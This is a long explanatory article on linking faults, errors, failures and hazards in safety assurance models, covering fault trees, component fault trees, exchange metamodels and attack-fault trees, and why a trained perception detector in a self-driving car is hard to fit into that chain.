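# Linking faults, errors, failures and hazards in one assurance model, and why learned components make it hard

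## What do fault, error, failure and hazard mean, and how does one lead to the next?

Safety engineers try to keep technical systems from harming people, property and the environment. When an accident involves a computer, they usually explain it by a causal chain in which a fault in the system produces an error, the error produces a failure, and the failure creates a hazard. An assurance model records that chain for one system, so an engineer can trace each hazard to its possible causes and match each safety measure to the link it breaks. The model supports an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

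Engineers developed the chain for hardware and hand-written programs. Many systems now also contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. A typical example is a neural network that finds vehicles in camera images. Researchers still use the chain for such systems. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025), a paper on perception in automated driving, cites it as a well-known example of the explanations safety engineers want, which cover how faults and failures cause one another across a system and not just how they correlate. Whether a learned component fits the chain depends a good deal on what the terms mean, and people use them in incompatible ways.

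### A car that has to stop

A self-driving car is travelling along a motorway at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), and another vehicle has broken down ahead in its lane. A camera sends 20 images a second to a neural network, the detector, which lists the vehicles in each image and their positions. A tracker, which is ordinary software, combines successive lists into objects that each have a position and a speed. A planner uses these objects to compute whether to brake, and the brakes carry out the command.

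Suppose the car is travelling at 25 metres per second and its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second. It needs 25²/(2 × 5) = 62.5 metres to stop. Suppose also that the detector can first pick out the broken-down vehicle at 125 metres. The car can then travel another 62.5 metres before it must brake. This takes 2.5 seconds, during which the camera takes 50 images.

The car also has an operational design domain, the conditions in which its designers intend it to operate. Under ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), a standard for driving functions that depend on sensing the surroundings, these conditions can be places, times, features of the environment or states of the car itself, such as its speed. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, describes the domain as an envelope against which assessors can determine hazards and harms. In this example,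 the domain is motorways in daylight at up to 25 metres per second. It includes sunny motorways with broken-down vehicles on them, so the car is meant to stop for such vehicles.

### From fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the usual definitions. It grew out of work that a joint committee of two professional bodies began in 1980. The definitions are easiest to follow in reverse order, because each one depends on the next.

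A failure is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. In the example, the failure occurs when the car should begin to brake and does not. Service is correct when it implements the system's function, which is what people intend the system to do and may differ from what they wrote down. A car can therefore comply fully with its specification and still fail, if the specification left out stationary vehicles. People may recognise such a failure only afterwards, from its consequences, which is why Avizienis and colleagues concede that failures can be "subjective and disputable".

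An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. If the tracker's list of objects omits the broken-down vehicle, that list is an error, even if no failure follows. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

A fault in the car's ordinary software can be dormant or active. For example, a programmer might add a rule to the tracker that deletes every object with a speed of zero, so that the car doesn't brake for lamp posts and road signs. The rule does no damage in flowing traffic, so the fault is dormant until a stationary vehicle in the lane activates it. It becomes dormant again once the car has passed the vehicle or hit it. Most internal faults cycle between the two states in this way. An engineer could reproduce this activation at will, but most of the faults left in large, complex software are harder to reproduce because they become active only under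 rare combinations of internal state and outside requests.

Once active, the fault produces an error. The error spreads within the tracker by internal propagation, as the computation turns one wrong state into others. The deleted object drops out of the list, then out of the count of objects ahead. The tracker fails when it passes the wrong list to the planner, and this failure acts on the planner as an external fault. The planner computes that the road is clear and sends no braking command, so the car drives on. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary of the functional-safety standard ISO 26262, uses "cascading failure" for a failure of one element that causes another to fail. It distinguishes this from common cause failure, in which a single event, such as a power cut, disables two elements directly.

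The chain is recursive because every component is itself a system with components of its own, down to parts whose inner structure the analyst cannot see or can ignore. The same event can therefore be a fault, an error or a failure, depending on where the analyst draws the boundary. Suppose the tracker has no fault of its own, and the detector omits the broken-down vehicle from its output. The omission is a failure of the detector and an external fault for the tracker. For the car as a whole it is an error, because part of the car's internal state is wrong but the effect has not yet reached the outside. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) draws its boundary at the same kind of interface. It covers perception faults whose observable effect is corrupted information delivered to motion planning.

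Many errors never lead to a failure. According to Avizienis and colleagues, whether an error causes the whole system to fail depends on the system's structure and behaviour. The most important part of the structure is any redundancy, which designers may have added for protection or which may be there by accident. Behaviour matters because the system may never use the erroneous part of its state, or may overwrite it in time. In the detector example, an omission in a single image uses up 1.25 of the car's 62.5 spare metres, and the next correct list corrects the error. An omission that lasts for all 50 images uses up the whole margin, and any longer omission means a collision. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which a perception component misses an object altogether and the vehicle collides at full speed without responding.

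The phrase "adjudged or hypothesized" means that naming a fault is a judgement. After a crash caused by the tracker's rule, one investigator could name the rule as the fault. Another could name the specification, which never mentioned stationary vehicles, and a third the decision to suppress false alarms by deleting objects. All three contributed, and each calls for a different repair. The rule belongs to a class that Avizienis and colleagues call deliberate, nonmalicious development faults. These generally result from trade-offs, and people often recognise them as faults only after a failure. So a fault in an assurance model is a claim that somebody has to defend. The detector may have no line of code comparable to the tracker's rule on which to base such a claim.

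The 2004 taxonomy classifies faults from eight basic viewpoints, including whether a fault arose in development or in use, inside or outside the system, in hardware or software, and with or without malice. It lists 31 of the 256 conceivable combinations as likely. These fall into three partly overlapping groups: development faults, physical faults (those that affect hardware) and interaction faults (those from outside the system). *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies machine learning to landing aircraft by camera, matches the sources of a model's wrong outputs to the same groups. Inputs from outside the operational design domain typically count as interaction faults, but inputs that will activate a development or physical fault are far harder to find.

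Failures are also classified by whether they affect the content or the timing of the service, whether they come with a warning signal, and how severe they are, from minor to catastrophic. The detector's omission is a content failure without a signal, because the planner receives a well-formed list with no indication that an entry is missing.

Countermeasures act at different points in this chain. Fault prevention keeps faults out of the system, and fault removal takes out some of those that get in. Fault tolerance leaves faults in place but stops the errors they cause from becoming system failures. Fault forecasting estimates how many faults remain and what they are likely to cause, but does not itself interrupt the chain.

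Security fits the same scheme. Avizienis and colleagues define an attack as a malicious external fault, and a vulnerability as an internal fault that enables an external one to harm the system. If somebody sticks a printed pattern on the back of the broken-down vehicle and the detector then misses the vehicle, the pattern is the attack, and whatever in the detector lets the pattern work is the vulnerability. External faults without malice can also depend on a vulnerability, as when radiation harms a system that lacks shielding. From the resulting error onwards, the chain is the same with or without an attack. However, ISO excludes cybersecurity threats from its car industry standard ISO 21448 and refers attacks to a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, so a team that follows ISO 21448 alone can end up with a model that contains no attacks.

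### Hazard and harm

The 2004 chain ends at failure. The paper grades failures by severity and defines safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment, but its index of definitions has no entry for hazard or harm. Safety standards extend the chain to both. ISO 21448 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by hazardous behaviour of the vehicle, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

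Whether a failure can hurt anyone depends on the surroundings. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. On an empty motorway this only slows the car needlessly, but it can kill someone if a lorry is close behind. Likewise, in the running example, omitting the broken-down vehicle from the list may not change how the car drives if that vehicle is on the hard shoulder.

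Sources differ on whether a hazard includes the situation the system is in. ISO ties the hazard to the vehicle's behaviour and treats the situation as a separate factor that contributes to the harm without being its source. Another such factor is lack of control over the resulting event, for instance because the driver is inattentive. Khlaaf describes hazards more broadly, as conditions that can result in a system producing harm. The broader sense is more useful here, so from now on "hazard" means a potential source of harm that arises from the system's behaviour together with its situation. Under this definition, a car's failure to brake is a hazard only in a situation where it could cause harm, such as when a stationary vehicle is 60 metres ahead in its lane.

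Hazards can also arise without a failure. Khlaaf argues that a system's intended behaviour may itself harm others, so engineers cannot equate safety with a system doing what its makers wanted. Hard braking for the broken-down vehicle is correct service, yet it endangers a motorcyclist who follows too closely. ISO 26262 addresses hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour. ISO 21448 adapts that standard's definition of hazard, replacing "malfunctioning" with "hazardous" so that it also covers functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in the specification or limits of performance that can lead to hazardous behaviour even when nothing is broken.

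### Two clashes over the word "error"

In machine learning, an error is usually a wrong output. Salvi and Trapp (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, write of monitors that detect "ML prediction errors". *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* uses "ML failures" for the same thing, incorrect predictions. Both terms are defensible, because a wrong output is a failure of the component and an error in the system around it. Problems arise when a reader applies a rate measured at one level to the other. A detector with an error rate of 2 per cent on a test set has failed, as a component, on 2 per cent of the test cases. How often the car will fail to brake is a different quantity. It may be far smaller, or it may be a serious problem if the missed detections come in long runs on one kind of vehicle.

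The other conflict is over the order of the chain. The vocabulary ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, *Systems and software engineering* (2017), lists five definitions of fault. The first is the manifestation of an error in software. An error here is a human action that produces an incorrect result, according to a manual from the software vendor Squoring that reproduces the standard's wording. On this reading, the error comes first, then the fault, then the failure. Khlaaf notes that the terms lack consistent meanings across standards and adopts this definition of fault for AI systems. But two of the vocabulary's other definitions put the fault before the error. The third defines a fault as a situation that can cause errors, and the fifth as a defect that could result in an error once activated.

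Most of the contradiction arises because "error" has two meanings: something that comes before the fault and something that comes after it. The table compares the usages.

| What happens in the example | Avizienis and colleagues | ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765 | Term from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The programmer misjudges which objects matter | mistake or bad decision | error (human action) | mistake |
| The rule sits in the tracker's code | fault | fault | fault |
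| The tracker's list lacks the vehicle | error | error (incorrect result) | error |
| The detector omits the vehicle from its output | failure of the detector, error in the car | error (incorrect result) | output error |
| The car does not brake | failure | failure | failure |

An "output error" is a wrong output of a learned component. It is always both a failure of that component and an error inside the system that contains it, and the term is meant to cover both.

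## How can the whole chain be held in one model?

Engineers had several ways to record the chain from fault to hazard long before learned components existed. Each covers only some of the links, so a project usually combines two or three and needs a common data format to connect them.

The methods are easiest to compare on a system small enough to analyse by hand. This example returns to the car on the motorway, but replaces the camera and the detector with two identical radars that measure the distance to whatever is ahead. A controller reads both radars and commands the brakes, and it needs only one working radar. The event to avoid is loss of braking, in which the car does not brake for a vehicle in its lane.

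### From cause to effect, and from hazard to cause

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the components. A failure mode is a way a component can fail, such as giving no output or a wrong value. The analyst lists the failure modes of every component and records how each one affects the neighbouring components and the whole system. For the radar car, the first rows could look like this.

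| Component | Failure mode | Effect on the controller | Effect on the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar A | no output | relies on radar B | none |
| Radar B | no output | relies on radar A | none |
| Radar A | reports an object that isn't there | registers an obstacle | brakes for no reason |
| Controller | no output | sends no command | does not brake |

The table traces one failure at a time from cause to effect. Both "no output" rows for the radars end in no effect, so the table doesn't show that the two failures together disable the brakes. But its coverage is broad, and the third row reveals another dangerous event that nobody had asked about, braking for no reason.

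Fault tree analysis runs from the unwanted event back to its causes. *JFTA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that analyse malfunctions, dates the method to Bell Laboratories in 1962. Boeing then took it into aerospace, and an international standard, IEC 61025, now defines it. The analyst picks one unwanted event, the top event, and asks what would be enough to cause it. Each answer gets the same question, until the analyst reaches basic events that nobody will break down further. Under an OR gate, any one of the events below is enough. Under an AND gate, all of them must occur. For the radar car the tree is:

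loss of braking = controller fails OR (radar A fails AND radar B fails)

A program can list the tree's minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that are enough to cause the top event. This tree has two, one containing only the controller's failure and the other containing the failure of both radars. The list can be made without numerical data and is often the most useful result, because a cut set with a single member identifies a part whose failure nothing else can make up for.

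The basic events in a fault tree are component failures, which are faults for the car, and the top event is the car's failure. A plain tree mostly leaves out errors because it does not represent time or past states. Its AND and OR gates cannot distinguish the camera detector's harmless omission in one image from an omission that lasts too long. The analyst has to include the duration in the event, as in "detector omits the vehicle for more than 50 images". Dynamic fault trees partly address this limitation. Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*, describe one of their gates, the Priority-AND, which triggers only if its inputs occur in a set order.

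The stationary vehicle ahead, which turns the car's failure into a hazard, is also missing from the tree. An analyst can add this situation as another event under an AND gate, but car makers more often leave it to a separate hazard analysis, which rates how often the situation arises, how severe the harm would be and whether the driver could still prevent it.

### Putting numbers on the tree

Suppose that in one hour of driving the controller fails with a probability of 10⁻⁷ and each radar with a probability of 10⁻⁴ (the figures are illustrative). If the radars fail independently, the probability that both fail in that hour is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸. The two cut sets together give:

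10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁸ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁷

An exact calculation would subtract the probability that both cut sets occur at once, but at 10⁻¹⁵ that probability is too small to matter. The controller contributes about nine tenths of the total, so spending money on better radars would reduce it very little.

The multiplication is only valid if the radars really are independent. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2024), in *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes*, describes independence as the standard assumption in fault tree analysis. Suppose instead that 1 per cent of radar failures are common cause failures, in which a failed power supply or ice on the bumper disables both radars at once. The shared event has a probability of 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶ and is enough on its own, so the sum becomes:

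10⁻⁷ + (0.99 × 10⁻⁴)² + 10⁻⁶ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶

The result is ten times higher, and 90 per cent of it comes from an event that the original tree did not contain. The extra radar still makes the loss of radar data about 100 times less likely, but the factor would be 10,000 if the two radars failed independently. To make the shared event as unlikely as a controller failure, the engineers would have to cut the shared fraction from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. That fraction cannot be derived from the tree, so somebody has to estimate it from field data or by carefully examining what the two radars have in common.

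The probabilities also depend on how long a dead radar can go unnoticed. Over ten unmonitored hours, each radar has a probability of about 10⁻³ of having failed. Even without a shared cause, the probability that both have failed is then 10⁻⁶, a hundred times the one-hour figure. The controller's probability rises only tenfold, also to 10⁻⁶. The pair of radars looked negligible after one hour but is as important as the controller after ten. This is a good reason to have a monitor that reports the first dead radar.

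Software raises a different difficulty because its faults are always systematic, as Meurville, Cuenot and colleagues (2013) point out in *Proposal for extension of meta-model for error failure and propagation analysis*, a document from the European car industry project SAFE. A scenario that causes the failure once causes it every time, so a failure rate can't describe it. To keep such faults from distorting the probability calculation, Meurville and colleagues recommend giving them a probability of 1 under an AND gate and 0 under an OR gate. This is cautious under the AND gate, because the result then depends only on the other inputs, but under the OR gate it leaves the fault out of the calculation.

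The calculation still gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ if the controller's program contains the tracker's rule that deletes stationary objects, because a calculation of this kind covers only random hardware failures. For the software, engineers rely on process evidence, meaning records of how people specified, reviewed and tested it.

### Trees that follow the components

In a large fault tree, the branches follow the analyst's reasoning, and one component may appear in many places. Someone replacing a radar has to find every place it appears. Component fault trees give each component a small tree of its own. *Verification of Component Fault Trees Using Error Effect Simulations* (2021) describes the elements of these trees. Output failure modes are failures visible at the component's output, and input failure modes are failures that can reach it from outside. Basic events originate inside the component,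 and gates connect all three.

A radar's output failure mode "no distance" occurs if the radar itself breaks or its input failure mode "no power" occurs. The analyst models the radar once, places two copies in the car's tree and connects both power inputs to whatever supplies them. If both radars depend on one supply, the tree gains a minimal cut set that contains only the supply's failure. *Combination of component fault trees and Markov chains* (2021) describes the same arrangement with two processors and one power supply. In a classic tree, the analyst would have to spot the shared supply and repeat its failure as the same event in both branches.

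This only reveals shared causes that are components. Ice on the bumper isn't in any parts list, so the analyst still has to think of it. Copying a component's tree can also hide a shared cause. *Model-Based Reliability and Safety* (2021) recommends such copying as the starting point for modelling redundancy, and it saves work. But if the copied tree includes the supply, the model will contain two supplies where the car has one.

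Component fault trees use the same mathematics as classic fault trees, since removing the input and output failure modes turns any component fault tree back into a classic one. They are easier to maintain because a change to one component stays within that component's tree. According to *Failure Mode Reasoning in Model Based Safety Analysis* (2020), one model can also serve several top events, here loss of braking and braking for no reason. In that paper's example, component fault trees yielded the same minimal cut sets as two established tools. Zeller's Siemens case study, *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, extends the method to functional insufficiencies and reports that different experts could write the trees for different components and then join them.

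Commercial tools have begun to adopt the idea. Ansys' *Component Fault Trees (CFT)*, a manual page for one such tool, explains how analysts can attach these trees to the parts of a system model. They can also include monitors, whose probability of missing an error is 1 minus the diagnostic coverage, the share of a given class of errors that the monitor detects in time. A monitor with 90 per cent coverage enters the tree as an event "monitor misses the error" with a probability of 0.1, joined to the error by an AND gate. An unconnected input counts as a basic event and can carry a default probability, so an analysis with a forgotten connection may look finished. The tool can convert the result into a plain fault tree for authorities that do not recognise the newer form. Ansys still labels the feature as beta and warns that its cut-set calculations are not yet fully qualified.

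### Error models attached to the architecture

Many projects already model their architecture as components, ports and connections. If engineers add failure behaviour to that model, a program can trace the connections and build the fault trees. In *Failure Logic Modelling*, Lisagor (2010) unifies such methods in a single metamodel.

Of these methods, HiP-HOPS (Hierarchically Performed Hazard Origin and Propagation Studies) is the closest to fault trees. For each component, the engineer records which internal malfunctions and input deviations cause each output deviation. For example, the controller gives no brake command if it fails internally or if distances are missing at both inputs. The program starts at the brakes, works backwards through the connections and assembles a fault tree, from which it can also derive an FMEA. Meurville and colleagues found the method simple and fast because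 it needs no simulation, but this also means an engineer cannot step through a failure to see how it unfolds. They compared it with AltaRica, a language that gives components states and transitions and allows simulation. However, few safety engineers master AltaRica, and it is hard to confirm that an AltaRica model matches the physical system.

The error annex of the Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL), a standard language for describing embedded systems, records more of the middle of the chain. Engineers declare types of error, such as a missing or late value, and specify the ports where each type can enter or leave a component. A component can produce an error, pass it on, convert it into another type or stop it. It can also have states, such as "working" and "degraded", and events that move it between them.

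Fault Propagation and Transformation Calculus focuses on how one type of failure turns into another. For example, a late radar reading can become a wrong speed in the controller, which can become a missing brake command. Each component has rules that map types of failure at its inputs to types at its outputs. The calculation starts with only the failures that components produce themselves. It applies all the rules, adds the resulting types to the outgoing connections, and repeats this until no new types appear, which must happen eventually because the list of types is finite. This forward calculation can handle feedback, as when the controller adjusts a radar based on the radar's own readings. A fault tree traced backwards through such a loop returns to where it started, and Meurville and colleagues note that loops make fault trees much harder to use.

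These models cover how a component's fault propagates and leads to the failure of the whole system. They include the hazard only if someone marks which deviations in the system's outputs are dangerous, and in which situations.

Similar automation exists for SysML, a widely used language for describing systems in diagrams. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reviews a plug-in that generates FMEAs and fault trees from SysML models. Its developers checked the results against manual analyses. Agreement between the two shows that the translation works, but it is weaker evidence that the analysis is complete, because a failure mode the engineers never thought of would be missing from both.

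### A shared data model

A car maker buys its radars, controllers and brakes from different companies, which use different methods and tools. *WAP* (2021), a paper on exchanging dependability information, calls it unrealistic to expect a whole value chain to adopt one method. It proposes an open metamodel that does not depend on any of these methods or tools. A metamodel defines which kinds of entries a model can contain and how they can be linked, much as a schema does for a database.

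SAFE's error metamodel describes each component from the outside and the inside. The outside view lists the external faults that can reach the component and the external failures that can leave it. The inside view, called error behaviour, relates those failures to external faults and to two kinds of fault in the component itself, internal faults and process faults. An internal fault may lead to a failure or be masked. A process fault is a design flaw, and the metamodel assumes that it can lead to any of the component's failures and that nothing masks it. The rule that deletes stationary objects would be a process fault. Engineers can write the inside view in SAFE's own simple logic or in HiP-HOPS, AltaRica or AADL.

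Propagation links then join a failure of one component to an external fault of the next. Every fault and failure has a malfunction type, usually a short list of the ways in which it can show itself. Meurville and colleagues give an example for brake pressure:

- too low: below 20 per cent of the requested value
- omission: below 10 per cent of the maximum pressure
- commission: above the requested value by more than 10 per cent of the maximum

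Taken literally, the omission rule would also flag a driver who correctly brakes lightly, at 5 per cent of the maximum, so even a list of three has to be worded carefully.

The types let a tool check links automatically. A link is valid only if the receiver's list includes every malfunction the sender can produce. Suppose the radar's supplier lists "no output", "late" and "object that isn't there", but the controller's supplier lists only the first two. The tool can reject the link, and the engineers learn that nobody has considered what the controller does when the radar reports an object that isn't there.

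The Open Dependability Exchange (ODE) metamodel covers more of the safety work. It came from DEIS, a European research project that aimed to give every component a digital dependability identity. According to *DEIS* (2021), this identity contains the component's dependability requirements, the arguments that it meets them and the supporting evidence. Fraunhofer IESE's *Digital Dependability Identity* depicts the metamodel as a layer beneath the analysis techniques and tools, so that a fault tree from one tool can be used in another. The next table compares the main entries of ODE with those of SAFE and EAST-ADL, the automotive architecture language on which SAFE builds. The ODE entries come from *Integrating Attack-Fault Trees in the ODE Metamodel*, by Grechi, de Oliveira and colleagues.

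| Part of the chain | SAFE and EAST-ADL | Open Dependability Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Origin in a component | internal fault, process fault | Cause, linked to a Failure |
| Propagation | error behaviour, propagation link | Gate |
| Failure | external failure | Failure, FMEAEntry |
| Hazard | Hazard, HazardousEvent | Hazard, RiskAssessment |
| Countermeasure | SafetyGoal, SafetyConstraint | DependabilityRequirement, Measure |

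A HazardousEvent in EAST-ADL combines a hazard with an operating situation, and so corresponds to "hazard" in the sense adopted earlier.

The argument needs a further format, usually the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM) from the Object Management Group, an industry consortium. *OntoGSN* (2025) lists version 2.3, from October 2023. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes SACM's three core concepts: a claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is concrete facts about the system, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. SACM stores arguments, artefacts and terminology in separate packages, and *ACCESS* (2024) stresses that a case can cite any single element of an engineering model. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) contrasts this with the Goal Structuring Notation, the common way of drawing assurance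 cases, which describes evidence in ordinary language and has no built-in link to the artefact.

These formats let an engineer trace the radar car example from the hazard to the evidence. The hazard is that the car does not brake while a stationary vehicle is in its lane. This hazard is linked to the failure "no brake command", which is linked through the fault tree's gates to the shared power supply. The requirement is that no single power fault may disable both radars, and giving each radar its own supply meets it. The assurance case contains the claim that this measure works, with references to the test report and the revised fault tree.

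A program can check much of this. It can find hazards without a requirement, requirements without a measure, and claims without evidence. It can also recalculate the cut sets and report any single-event cut set that the requirements forbid. *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* (2020) describes ACME, a tool that traces an assurance case down to individual model elements, validates the engineering artefacts the case refers to, and identifies which parts of the case a change affects. If the car maker switches to another radar, such a tool can list every claim that relied on the old one. DEIS proposed running dependability checks automatically when components are put together, even in the field.

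*ACCESS* noted in 2024 that no existing approach or tool yet supported the complete model-based assurance cases that SACM makes possible. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) finds that the frameworks built on SACM deal with a case's structure, consistency, evolution and uncertainty, but do not produce the evidence. Whether a piece of evidence applies is also largely a human decision. *Assurance Envelopes for Autonomous Coding Agents* (2026) uses an algorithm to choose the sufficient evidence for a software change that takes the fewest resources to obtain, but assumes it is already known which evidence applies to which claim. A tree that omits the ice on the bumper could still pass all of these checks, because the entries it does contain could all be complete and consistent.

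### Adding attackers

An attack counts as a fault, so it should fit into a fault tree as another basic event. An attack that jams both radars at once adds a cut set with a single member. If an attack takes several steps, analysts can draw an attack tree, with the attacker's goal at the top and the steps below it, and attach it to the fault tree at the point where the attack causes a failure. The combined model is called an attack-fault tree. Pekaric and colleagues give the example of a drone that crashes into a person because its control messages get lost. The loss can be caused either by a poor connection or by an attacker who identifies the receiving components and floods them with traffic.

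Grechi and colleagues found that the exchange metamodel did not allow this. In its second version an attack could cause a "security violation", but the attack itself could not stand under a gate. They propose making Attack a kind of Failure. Their example is a car that brakes without reason and is hit from behind. The tree has five minimal cut sets:

- a blurred image from the front camera
- a fault in the camera's recognition system
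- forcing a door and installing false software from a USB stick
- cloning the key and installing it in the same way
- gaining access to the network and installing it remotely

The top event is a rear collision, but the situation is again missing because no event represents a vehicle following closely behind. Grechi and colleagues also left out that the cameras and the laser distance sensor could compensate for one another, because they lacked space.

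Steiner (2016), in *Integrating Security Concerns into Safety Analysis of Embedded Systems*, added attacks to the component fault trees of an off-road robot, an adaptive cruise control, a smart farming system and an infusion pump. In all four, he found causes of failure that the ordinary trees did not include, and some scenarios could occur without any component failing.

The numbers are harder to defend. Pekaric and colleagues want a fully automatic analysis, so they take the probability of an attack from a public scoring system that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a known vulnerability. They deliberately leave out attacker profiles, which take expert work and can create a false sense of security if they are wrong. But attackers can choose when to act, and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg shows why this matters with a two-component example. Each component has a 0.5 probability of failing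 by accident, and it goes down only if it fails and an attacker also spends 10 units on it. Disabling either component shuts down the system. An attacker who can't see which components have failed can spend 10 units for a 50 per cent chance of success, or 20 units for 75 per cent. One who can see the failures first has a 75 per cent chance for an average of 7.5 units, and never spends more than 10.

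Accidents and attacks are therefore not independent when the attacker can watch, and a single probability for the top event does not show this. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg treats cost and probability separately and calculates the best trade-offs between them. *Querying Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025) uses trees that combine attacks, faults and defences, because neither attack-fault trees nor attack-defence trees cover all three. The field has no settled method. *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of such models, which found none that precisely represents how safety and security interact.

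### Three assumptions

Engineers can use these methods on conventional systems because three assumptions usually hold: a specification defines what the system should do, someone can list the ways each component fails, and every basic event is supported by failure data or process evidence.

Analysts need a specification to decide which outputs belong in the tree. Meurville and colleagues define a malfunction as a deviation from expectations, which may come from requirements, design documents, standards or experience. For brake pressure, the reference is easy to find because the car can compare the requested value with the measured one. But if the specification omits stationary vehicles, there is no malfunction to enter in the tree when a controller ignores them. This is one reason some teams also use methods that do not start from component failures, such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis.

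The list of failure modes has to be finite and short enough to work with. A radar can report infinitely many wrong distances, but all distances that are much too long have about the same effect on the controller, so one entry covers them. Matching malfunction types, repeatedly applying propagation rules and searching for cut sets all depend on such lists.

The evidence for the basic events depends on the type of component. Hardware failure rates come from many identical parts that have run for many hours in comparable conditions. Hand-written software has no such rate, but a reviewer can compare the program with its requirements line by line and test its branches one by one. Both kinds of evidence are in doubt for learned components. Zeller's reasons why these are hard to assure include an incomplete specification, given only by example, and a structure that engineers can hardly break down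 into blocks they understand.

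## What counts as a fault in a component that was trained?

Suppose the vehicle broken down in the car's lane is a lorry with an empty flatbed trailer, which from behind looks like a low platform on wheels. The detector omits it from 60 images in a row, ten too many for the car to stop in time. The output error is easy to establish afterwards, because the trailer is in the recorded images but missing from the detector's lists. The fault is harder to find, because the computer ran the program and weights (the numbers set during training) that the developers released, and every calculation was correct. An engineer who looks for something like the tracker's rule for deleting stationary objects finds millions of weights and no rule that anybody wrote.

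*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022), a paper on fault detection in automated vehicles, calls one version of this case an "out-of-distribution sample". A camera-based detector can be in this failure mode when an image is unlike its training data. The code runs successfully, but engineers should expect the detection to be wrong. The paper keeps claims about why the detector went wrong separate from the record of its mistakes, by assigning the failure mode to the detector module and missed or misclassified objects to the module's output.

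The engineer can't compare the detector with a complete specification either. According to Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, nobody can specify the correct output for every input except in the most trivial applications. Even "detect a pedestrian in the road" leaves a lot open: who counts as a pedestrian, at what distance and how far hidden the detector must find one, and how many wrong outputs in succession the car can tolerate. Burton therefore recommends a contract. Whenever an input meets certain assumptions about the surroundings, the output must satisfy certain guarantees:

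for every input i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

A(i) means that the input meets the assumptions, M(i) is the system's output, and G means that this output satisfies the guarantees. For the motorway car, the assumptions could be daylight and a speed of at most 25 metres per second. One guarantee could be that the detector never omits a vehicle in the lane from more than 50 images in a row. Others could limit how much a small change in the image may alter the output, or require that detections with a stated confidence of 0.8 are correct about 80 per cent of the time. Nobody can prove that the system meets such a contract for all inputs, so Burton accepts a sufficiently high probability that it does. The 60 omissions breach the contract, but this establishes only that the detector failed, and the engineer still has nothing to enter as the fault.

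### Mistakes by developers

One option is to keep the meaning that "fault" has in ordinary software, where a fault is a defect that someone's mistake in building the component left in the code, settings or data. In 2020, Humbatova and colleagues published a taxonomy of such faults in deep learning, based on 375 real cases.

*Taxonomy of Faults in Attention-Based Neural Networks* (Jahan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise for networks with attention, a mechanism that gives some parts of the input more weight than others. The researchers retrieved 861 bug reports and discussions from 2021 to 2024 and identified 555 faults from 96 projects. Only 27.6 per cent fitted the 2020 taxonomy, 20.4 per cent were general programming faults, and 52 per cent fitted no existing taxonomy. The sample probably overstates the share of new faults, because the researchers searched for words such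 as "attention" and "transformer", but the 2020 taxonomy still had large gaps when applied to these newer networks.

One of their examples concerns BERT, a language model that can store intermediate results and reuse them when its input grows longer. With one setting for word positions, the program did not update the positions of the new words. As a result, the attention weights were wrong and corrupted the output without any error message. This is a fault exactly as Avizienis and colleagues define it. It lay dormant until somebody combined that setting with the reuse of stored results, and a programmer could repair it. The motorway car could have a similar fault if its software passed the colours of each image to the detector in a different order from the training program.

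Such studies can't settle the case of the trailer, because they include only faults that somebody managed to locate. Jahan and colleagues accepted only closed GitHub issues, where developers had already confirmed and resolved the fault, and required an error message, a piece of code or a clear description. These rules help make the taxonomy reliable, but they would probably exclude a detector that misses flatbed trailers even though its code is correct.

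Calling the shortage of trailers in the training data a mistake stretches the idea, but it is sometimes fair, for instance if the developers knew that their images came from a road closed to lorries. But no finite set of images contains every vehicle in every position, so even careful developers leave something out. Whether a particular gap was a mistake may become clear only after an accident.

### Insufficiencies and triggering conditions

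ISO 21448 models cause and effect without assigning blame. A specific condition of the driving scenario, called a triggering condition, activates a functional insufficiency in the detector's specification or performance. The detector then produces an output insufficiency, which contributes to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle, either alone or together with output insufficiencies of other elements. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) lists missed objects, ghost objects and wrongly predicted trajectories as output insufficiencies, so for a learned component the term means much the same as "output error".

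In the example, the triggering condition is an empty flatbed trailer ahead in the lane. The performance insufficiency is that the detector recognises low, flat vehicles poorly, and the output insufficiency is the omission. The hazardous behaviour is that the car drives on. If the developers' requirements had mentioned only cars, vans and box lorries, the omission would also involve an insufficiency of specification.

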